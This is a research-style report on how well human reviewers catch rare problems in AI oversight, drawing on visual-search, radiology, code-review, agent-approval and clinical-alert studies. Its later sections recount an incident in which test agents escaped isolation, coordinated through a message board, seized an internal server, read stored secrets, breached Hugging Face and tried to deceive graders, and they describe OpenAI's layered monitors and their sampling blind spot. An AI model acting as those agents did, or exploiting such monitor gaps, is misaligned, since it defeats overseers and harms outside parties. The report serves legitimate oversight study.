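*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for targets. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that no target was there, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell a target from other objects did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

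People can therefore miss more problems without becoming worse at seeing them. Suppose a reviewer mentally rates how suspicious each transcript is. Harmless transcripts score 0 on average and bad ones 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A reviewer who escalates everything above 1 catches 84% of the bad transcripts and wrongly escalates 16% of the harmless ones. If the same reviewer escalates only those above 2, these figures fall to 50% and 2%.

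For a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and counts both kinds equally, the best threshold is

threshold = d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) ÷ d

where d is the distance between the two averages and p is the share of transcripts that are bad. If half are bad, the threshold is 1. If one in a hundred is bad, it is 3.3, and the reviewer catches only about 10% of them. Raising the threshold is a sensible response to rarity when a missed problem costs no more than a false alarm. In AI oversight a miss can cost far more, and if it costs 99 times as much, the best threshold goes back to 1. A manager who complains about every needless escalation pushes reviewers in the wrong direction.

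People also tend to stop searching sooner when targets are rare. This does more damage in a long transcript than in a single image, because a reviewer who stops halfway never sees the later steps. Lowering the threshold for flagging a problem cannot make up for that.

Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. Radiologists and airport screeners show it too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Most remedies have not worked well. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including pairing searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and these also increased false alarms. That result is part of the argument for seeded cases.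 Rewarding people for finding rare targets also reduces the effect, though *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rarity had more influence than reward.

Habit accounts for some of the misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people sometimes get so used to responding "nothing here" that they do it too quickly. Pressing an approval button hundreds of times a day could plausibly have the same effect on reviewers.

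*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label data for AI systems that detect rare events. Combining several people's labels usually reduced misses, but it failed to do so in one condition where 10% of items were targets, because individuals were missing more than half of them. If three reviewers each independently miss 60% of problems, a majority vote misses 65%. Escalating an item whenever at least one reviewer flags it would cut misses to 22% but cause more false alarms.

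The shift in the meta-analysis was larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Reviewers may never learn whether a flag they dismissed was harmless, so the shift may be smaller for them. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted ambiguous items without feedback and, as one category became rarer, began to count milder cases as belonging to it. Deciding whether an agent's conduct is "concerning" is a similar judgement, so a month with few serious cases might lead reviewers to escalate trivial conduct.

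### Faster reading

In a 2015 experiment by Sokolovskaya and colleagues, five radiologists each read 12 abdominal and pelvic CT scans at their normal speed and another 12 at a faster speed. The scans came from a teaching hospital and varied in complexity, according to Radiology Monthly's *Significant Number Of Misses and Mistakes May Occur* (2015). The radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at the faster speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried.

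This was a pilot study, and it counted misses per scan, so its results do not give a catch rate. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports the criticism that many papers on the subject generalize about the whole profession from a few radiologists and a few scans.

Studies of routine work have found weaker effects of speed. A two-year study at a London teaching hospital concluded that speed contributed less to errors than other human and technical factors did, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020). *Computed tomographic colonography* examined slower readings, with radiologists taking about 30 minutes over each scan they judged normal. Those who took longer found more polyps, but 16% more time was associated with only 1% more detections. Both studies observed radiologists working at their usual speeds. Fast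 readers may be more skilled, so neither study shows what happens when a backlog forces a careful reader to hurry.

Time pressure can also change how people use a machine's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), trained pathology experts assessed tissue images with AI support, half of them under time limits. The experts relied on the AI more when time was short, though professional experience seemed to reduce their reliance. If reviewers of agent transcripts behave similarly, an overloaded team will rely more on its monitor's verdicts when it has less time to notice errors in them.

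### Wrong advice from a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without enough checking. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters had written the suggestions, making the first ten correct to establish the system's credibility and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

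| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. According to the review, the figures should not be applied directly to practice, because nobody was using a real AI tool.

Other experiments also found that wrong AI output misleads reviewers, but they differ on how well experience protects against it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which an AI had marked aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers judged such scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times both with and without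 it. Warnings may not be enough to prevent these errors, as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians, some of them experts, followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

Wrong advice can lead people to make worse decisions than they would with no advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians chose the right treatment in 62% of cases alone and in 50% with an inaccurate AI. When the AI withheld some of its predictions, they chose correctly in 55% of cases but made more false-negative errors. Oversight teams should probably worry about the equivalent error, in which a reviewer assumes that a transcript is safe because it wasn't flagged.

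### People checking the work of language models

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to everyday review of an AI agent. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automated checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case but passed every check. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

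Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. They had no deadline, so time pressure cannot explain the other 43. In 79% of the failures, the participant rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced the failures to several points in the process. Some participants ran only general checks, some ran tests that could not have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

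Skill made a large difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The defect itself mattered even more, with success ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a single catch rate for a reviewer would hide most of this variation.

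Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing a defect takes time too, so this difference does not establish that five more minutes would have led participants to catch the defects they missed. Participants who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% against 43%), presumably reading or thinking.

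In the same experiment, alertness may have faded quickly after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but the second figure comes from six people. Across all the task orders, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure. Their success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Practice, the feedback or both could explain that increase.

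*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of people who read the record of an agent's steps, as reviewers of offline alerts do. Participants missed small errors with large consequences when they used an existing display that listed every step alongside summaries. The researchers later designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. A team that judged such a tool by speed and user satisfaction would think it had improved its oversight.

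People often let an AI agent overstep its task even when it must ask permission before acting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of participants decided on an agent's actions as permission prompts appeared. They approved 96 of the 238 requests (40%) in which the agent was overstepping its task.

Professionals reviewing familiar material do not necessarily do better. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct the error adequately, and 35% to 45% sent the draft unedited, according to epocrates. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician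 sent at least one reply containing an error. Even so, 75% of participants considered the drafts safe.

Human review can work well in other conditions. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people corrected notes from speech recognition. Those notes contained many errors, and garbled words are often easy to notice. The review warns that omissions may be harder to spot, because the reader has to realise that something is missing. Reviewers face the same difficulty with a transcript in which an agent skipped a safety check.

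Several studies tested whether seeing a model's answer or reasoning helps people judge it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed participants a model's top two answers to questions where it had low confidence. Accuracy rose on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly but did not meaningfully improve on the 76 it had got wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on its predictions, and much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions.

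Keeping a person's judgement separate from the model's can improve overall accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two arrangements. In the usual one, people see the AI's advice and then decide. In the other, a person and an AI judge independently, and a second person settles any disagreement. The independent arrangement was more accurate across ten datasets, mainly because the second person tended to confirm the AI when it was right. An oversight team's job is to find cases where the AI is wrong, so it would gain less than the overall improvement in accuracy.

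### When a good system makes errors rare

As an agent improves, its most obvious errors usually disappear first, because developers and automated tests can find them. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* readily dealt with defects that made a check fail, but missed most of the others. As tests remove the defects that make checks fail, the errors left for people to find will increasingly be the kind that participants missed.

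After seeing a system succeed, reviewers have less reason to check its work. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their experiment, and one described examining a system's work at first, then handing the work over once the system seemed reliable. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models this as a choice in which a checker who expects fewer errors checks less, but it tested the model on an AI reviewer and provides no direct evidence about people. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in field data on agent-written code, where approvals rose as comments fell.

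Fewer errors can get through in total even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. To illustrate with the figures from Wolfe and colleagues, suppose reviewers read 10,000 items. If half are bad and reviewers miss 7% of those, 350 get through. If one in a hundred is bad and they miss 30%, only 30 do. Errors fall by a factor of 50, but missed errors fall by a factor of about 12. The better system is still much safer per item, but if people respond by giving it twelve times as much work, about as many errors get through as before. Those errors may also be more serious.

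None of these experiments on AI output tests that sequence directly, because the experimenters made errors common. Four of the six programming tasks and four of the 18 patient messages contained a defect. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways to make people think harder about AI-written plans and drafts, and three of its five tasks contained errors. A proper test would give trained reviewers hundreds of agent transcripts, vary the share with a problem from perhaps 20% down to 1%, and vary the time available separately.

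### How well the results transfer to oversight teams

Visual search usually takes seconds, and half the mammograms in the English study took 36 seconds or less to read. Reading a transcript can take many minutes and requires the reviewer to follow an argument or remember an earlier step. Results about where the eye stops searching may therefore not apply to transcript review, but results about how much evidence a person demands before raising an alarm seem more likely to apply, since a reviewer makes that decision however long the reading took. The programming experiment lasted minutes per task and involved reasoning about requirements, so it deserves more weight here than a study of 36 participants otherwise would.

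Unlike the specialists on oversight teams, most laboratory volunteers are not experts in the material they review. Expertise appears to help reviewers resist wrong advice more than it helps them catch rare problems. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) adds to the radiology results, finding that tutors judging educational decisions went wrong in 66% of the cases where an AI label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for online volunteers. The difference of 9.5 percentage points is useful, but the tutors still followed bad advice most of the time. Expert reviewers may also be given transcripts outside their field, where they are effectively novices.

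Volunteers also know that no patient or company will suffer if they miss something, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues regard as a serious weakness of laboratory research on attention. Real consequences may well make reviewers more careful, but not necessarily better at judging a machine. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), when participants stood to lose more, they deliberated for longer but tended to defer more often to incorrect AI recommendations.

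Reviewers respond to how rare problems are in the list they read, and triage changes that rarity. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* raises the possibility that when AI sorts mammograms by risk, a list with more cancers in it may shift the radiologist's threshold. In the earlier monitoring example, the second automated check raises the share of real problems in the queue from about one flag in 107 to about one in eight, which should make reviewers readier to see a problem. Only about one in 500 of the discarded flags is a real problem, so the people who audit them should be less ready to see one. A team that assumes a 90% catch rate for its main queue should therefore assume a lower rate for the audit when it decides how many discarded flags to sample.

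## Records of everyday review: code, agent approvals and clinical alerts

Logs of ordinary work cover months or years of real decisions, which no laboratory experiment can match. But nobody planted errors in that work, so the number of problems reviewers missed is usually unknown.

### Code review after a company adopted AI

Software companies keep unusually complete records of review. A developer who wants to change shared code opens a pull request, colleagues comment on it or approve it, and the system records when each step happened. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged into the shared code within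 a year. The engineers had AI tools with no usage limits.

By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The company's total volume of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount each reviewer had to read probably more than doubled.

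| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers do not appear to have done less, although these shares alone could give that impression. If the shares and the total volume start from the same months, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

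A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully, since some changes need no comment and colleagues sometimes talk in person. But when the load doubles and only approvals without comment increase, it is reasonable to suspect that reviewers are reading hurriedly. *Habituation at the Gate* found the same pattern of more approvals and fewer comments.

The company's overall pull request delay fell after peaking in 2025 because fewer pull requests went through slower human review. At the peak, the slowest tenth of all pull requests took at least 66 hours from first change to completion. Among pull requests with a human comment, the equivalent figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the fall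 in human review was a management decision rather than a lapse by tired reviewers.

Human review thinned because of the total volume of code, and reviewers did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to completion.

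### What a flat revert rate can mean

Failures did not obviously rise as review became thinner. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. The share of all pull requests that undid an earlier change also fell slightly.

One explanation is that the review was sound. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the missing human comments may have been mostly about style. The other is that more faults got through and nobody noticed them. A revert happens only after somebody spots a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it:

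share of changes reverted = share faulty × share of faults review misses × share of missed faults later reverted

Suppose 10% of changes are faulty, reviewers miss 30% of the faulty changes, and developers later revert half of the ones reviewers missed. The revert rate is 1.5%. If reviewers start missing 60% and developers revert only a quarter of the missed ones, perhaps because they understand AI-written code less well, the revert rate is still 1.5%. But the share of changes that are faulty and never reverted has tripled, from 1.5% to 4.5%.

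Developers may also repair faults without reverting anything. In the study's model, bug-fix pull requests per developer grow 2.6 times at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers had no records from the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones.

The researchers did look for quick repairs. Within a week of merging an AI-written pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open one that added a feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than unusually occupied with repairs. This is decent evidence against many obvious defects, but the measure misses faults that a colleague repaired, that surfaced months later or that are still in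 the code.

### Approving an agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue": people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, the company began making auto mode the default on several plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

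According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. It is impossible to tell from this rate alone whether users are inattentive or the requests are mostly harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 3% of the safe ones. A user who catches every dangerous request would approve 96.9% of all requests, and a user who catches only one in seven dangerous requests would approve 97.0%.

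Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous command.

In a test of agent approvals, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

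| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible reason, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Shorter sessions would not have fixed the larger problem, which is that testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

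These testers had no project at risk, and each saw only one dangerous command, so a developer protecting their own work might do better. Participants in the earlier experiment on permission policies approved 40% of the requests in which an agent overstepped its task, while these testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it used the study to justify a change to its product. Still, the gap between people and the classifier is very large. The 97% probably means that most approvals are correct because most commands are routine, and that the habit of approving gives little protection against the rare dangerous one.

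Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed. The 97% excludes actions allowed in these ways because nobody saw a prompt for them.

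Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the test because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage for that mode falls even if the number of harmful sessions does not.

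Removing prompts may also move work to other reviewers. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, though they may have been more productive to begin with. If auto mode causes even part of that increase, it gives their colleagues more code to read.

### How much review different agents need

A team can also use an agent's stated confidence to decide which of its work a person checks. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 agent systems and 750 questions from clinical audits. Each agent received a patient's record and a question, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It returned a verdict and a percentage for its confidence. For each system, the researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold below which a clinician would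 review the verdict, then tested that threshold on the other half.

In the READY comparison mentioned earlier, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases to reach 76% reliability, compared with 29.6% of Claude Sonnet 5's. The two systems were almost equally accurate alone, but Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Across the 16 systems, this ability was almost unrelated to accuracy, so an organisation cannot predict its reviewers' workload from a benchmark score.

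No clinicians took part. The researchers assumed that a reviewer would get 90% of the referred cases right, which is a generous assumption for an overloaded team. The combined reliability is

reliability = share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy

At 90% reviewer accuracy, this gives 82.8% for GPT-5.4 and 85.6% for Sonnet 5. If tired reviewers got only 70% right, the figures would fall to about 75% and 80%, and GPT-5.4 would miss the target. By the study's stricter statistical test, the arrangement works with GPT-5.4 only if reviewers are right at least 80.5% of the time. The threshold is 67.7% for Sonnet 5, which sends reviewers less work.

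The gap between the two systems, 39.2% versus 29.6%, can vary because agents tend to state their confidence in coarse steps, so the nearest usable threshold may send far more cases to review than the target requires. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen separated its right and wrong answers better, yet Qwen needed review for 61.9% of cases and MiniMax for 33.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values and met the target only by sending every case to a person.

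The reliability target matters even more. At 85% reliability, every system needed people to review over 90% of its cases, partly because the reviewers were assumed to be wrong 10% of the time. If an organisation wants reliability close to its reviewers' accuracy, using confidence to select cases for review saves little of their time.

### Clinical alerts

Clinicians were responding to automated warnings long before coding agents existed. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care centres in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians' computer system issued about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders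 and almost none of the drug warnings.

The researchers tested two explanations for this. The first was overload, in which people have too many alerts, or too many uninformative ones, to pick out those that matter. The second was desensitisation, in which people respond less to a particular alert the longer they have been seeing it.

The results favoured overload as the explanation. Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per patient visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily. However, in an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell steadily from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

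If an extra reminder per visit caused the 30% drop in acceptance, clinicians would follow slightly fewer reminders in total. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and, at 19% acceptance, acted on about 0.61 of them. With 4.2 reminders and an acceptance rate 30% lower, the clinician would act on about 0.56. Whether the extra reminder caused the drop is uncertain because the study compared different clinicians. The study adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians who received more reminders may also have received less relevant ones. The number of interruptions also cannot fully explain the drop, since clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more of the reminders.

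The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year showed no link with acceptance, but workload could still do harm. Queues depend on work per available hour, which annual totals don't measure. A part-time clinician who rushes through crowded days can have as many visits in a year as a full-time one with time to spare.

A low acceptance rate is a problem only if clinicians should have accepted more of the alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, combined studies of drug-interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode an average of 79.8% of the alerts. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another, so similar override rates can reflect mostly good or mostly bad judgement.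 Only five of the 44 studies in the review assessed patient outcomes.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that researchers checked 382 alerts about 20 drugs against medical records and judged 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had deliberately chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure does not describe alerts in general. A doctor who dismissed all of these alerts unread would have been right about 93% of the time but would have missed all 28 relevant ones.

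Clinicians answer alerts while treating patients, much as Claude Code's users answer prompts while trying to finish a program. A safety team that reads flagged transcripts has no other task to interrupt, so it may cope better with the same number of flags. The finding about repeats seems more likely to apply to safety teams. When one malfunctioning agent triggers the same flag forty times, the reviewer learns little from the last thirty-nine and may start dismissing that kind of flag before a different fault triggers one.

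### Causes and comparison groups

A log can show how much work arrived, how long people took and how often they said yes. To find out why any of these changed, researchers need to compare those people with others whose circumstances stayed the same, and the answer can depend heavily on whom they choose for the comparison.

The code study's estimates of how much AI raised each developer's output vary with the method, although all three come from the same logs. Comparing developers before and after they adopted AI tools gives an average increase of about 42%. When He and colleagues also allowed for changes that affected everyone in a given month, the increase fell to about 22%. Under a stricter method, which used only developers who had not yet adopted AI as the comparison, it was about 14% and hard to distinguish from chance. He and colleagues argue that the strictest method understates an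 effect that grows with use.

Their figures on the decline in human review have no comparison group, because the whole company moved towards automated review at the same time. The monthly totals would look much the same whether reviewers ran out of time, managers decided that some code no longer needed human review, or everyone came to trust the AI reviewers.

Finding the missed problems requires re-examining past decisions, as the researchers did with the 382 medication alerts. A software company could ask experienced engineers to re-read a random sample of changes approved without comment, both by reviewers whose workload had risen sharply and by colleagues whose workload had not. If the overloaded reviewers had missed more faults in comparable code, that would link the faults to workload far more closely than any revert rate can.

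## Laboratories' monitoring records and incident reports

When an AI company publishes an account of a problem its monitoring missed, the problem is already known to be real. Readers can follow it through each stage of review and see where staff lost track of it, which they cannot do with approval logs and revert rates. But the company investigates itself and decides what to publish.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face breach

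In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and went looking for the answers. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, gives times for the main events, and its companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds some detail about who knew what.

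| Date in 2026 | What happened on the human side |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of disallowed internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5–6 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. They rebuilt it and revoked credentials |
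| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face without OpenAI noticing |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An alert at 12:03 UTC led responders to another ExploitGym run. They began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two incidents |

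According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. These are different failures, and most of the early ones were failures to act.

In June, the alert worked and responders read it. They understood much of the problem, recognising that agents were using the server to exchange messages and get around the network, but they let the run continue. Coverage that day was adequate to find the problem, two weeks before the breach.

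By July 5, an internal team and a group of responders had each seen agents passing messages, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, according to OpenAI. They treated the event as a security fault in one server and repaired that fault competently. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and the agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight UTC on July 8.

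From then until July 19, the problem was a lack of monitors. OpenAI ran automated monitors that read its models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), but it had concentrated them on employees' use of coding agents. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of a later OpenAI post, reports that no monitor for misaligned behaviour was active on these evaluations. Reviewers therefore had no flags to read, regardless of how much time they had.

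After the incident, OpenAI ran improved monitors over millions of stored training and evaluation records. It found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during a training run that helped produce the main model involved. The agents wrote openly about some of this conduct, including attempts to deceive the automated graders. These records went unread at the time because nobody had run a monitor on them.

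Even without a monitor, reading a small number of well-chosen transcripts might have helped. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A reviewer who read only transcripts from the unsolved tasks would have come across tasks discussed on the board about four times as often as one who read transcripts at random. OpenAI could have known beforehand which tasks were unsolved, but they are the obvious place to look only in hindsight.

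### Whether overload played a part

In its technical report, OpenAI describes missing monitors and poor escalation, and does not blame reviewer overload. It plans to define which behaviours require escalation, which teams must take part and who may stop an activity. It also plans more monitoring and faster shutdown, but does not propose adding reviewers.

The test from the opening section is whether competent reviewers would have found the problem with more hours and the same tools. In June, they found most of it in the hours they had. With more time, they might have read the agents' reasoning and taken the matter more seriously, but a rule requiring such a run to stop would have helped more. Between July 8 and July 18, extra hours would have helped only if someone had spent them looking through unflagged records.

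Overload could still have contributed without appearing in the report. An on-call responder with a long list of alerts has a reason to settle each one quickly, and leaders dealing with an outage may have no time to look up what colleagues saw in May. OpenAI has not published how many other alerts the June responders had that day, how long they spent on this one or how many people were on duty, all of which an outsider would need to know to judge whether overload played a part.

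The three alerts came on Saturday, June 27, on Sunday, July 5, just after a national holiday, and on Sunday, July 19. The July 19 alert came at 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and responders began stopping the runs at 10:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of one of OpenAI's own servers. The dates are only weak evidence that low weekend staffing slowed the response, because three alerts are far too few to establish a pattern and responders may have been at their desks throughout. But agents run on weekends, and a team's capacity on a Sunday morning can be much lower than its weekly average.

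METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published a separate investigation of the incident on the same day as OpenAI. OpenAI says that investigation covers the models' alignment, meaning why the agents behaved as they did. It is a useful check on OpenAI's account of the agents, but less useful for checking the company's account of what staff knew and decided. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its working practices shaped the response.

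### Automated layers before a person

OpenAI first changed its procedure for human responders. Under the rules in the August report, a monitor should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Paged responders may end the experiment. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

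That last rule requires responders to pause a run unless they can show that the alert is false, whereas the responders on June 27 saw no need to stop the run. Under the new rule, a shortage of reviewers should stop research instead of letting a suspicious agent continue. At 83% utilisation, the team of six in the earlier queueing example would leave about a fifth of its cases unopened for more than half an hour, so even a moderately busy team would cause many pauses. Researchers who want their experiments resumed may then press responders to call alerts false.

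On October 29, OpenAI described the monitoring that feeds these alerts. It has four layers, which use little computing power on most activity and more on whatever looks suspicious, according to both Diario TI and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

| Layer | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity. These small classifiers accept many false alarms so as to miss little |
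| AI reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools |
| Investigating agent | The agent's full history, with the ability to run code in an isolated environment |
| Automated inquiry, for sensitive work | The transcript alongside network logs and other records, before a decision to alert a person |

The probes may fail to recognise new kinds of misbehaviour, so OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity they do not flag. An incident that the probes miss has only a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer this way, and it takes 59 unrelated missed incidents for a 95% chance that at least one does. The sample is therefore better at exposing a blind spot in the probes than at catching any particular incident. OpenAI's riskiest work does not depend on the sample because, according to NDTV Profit, internal coding traffic and the reinforcement learning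 of frontier models (training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks) skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer.

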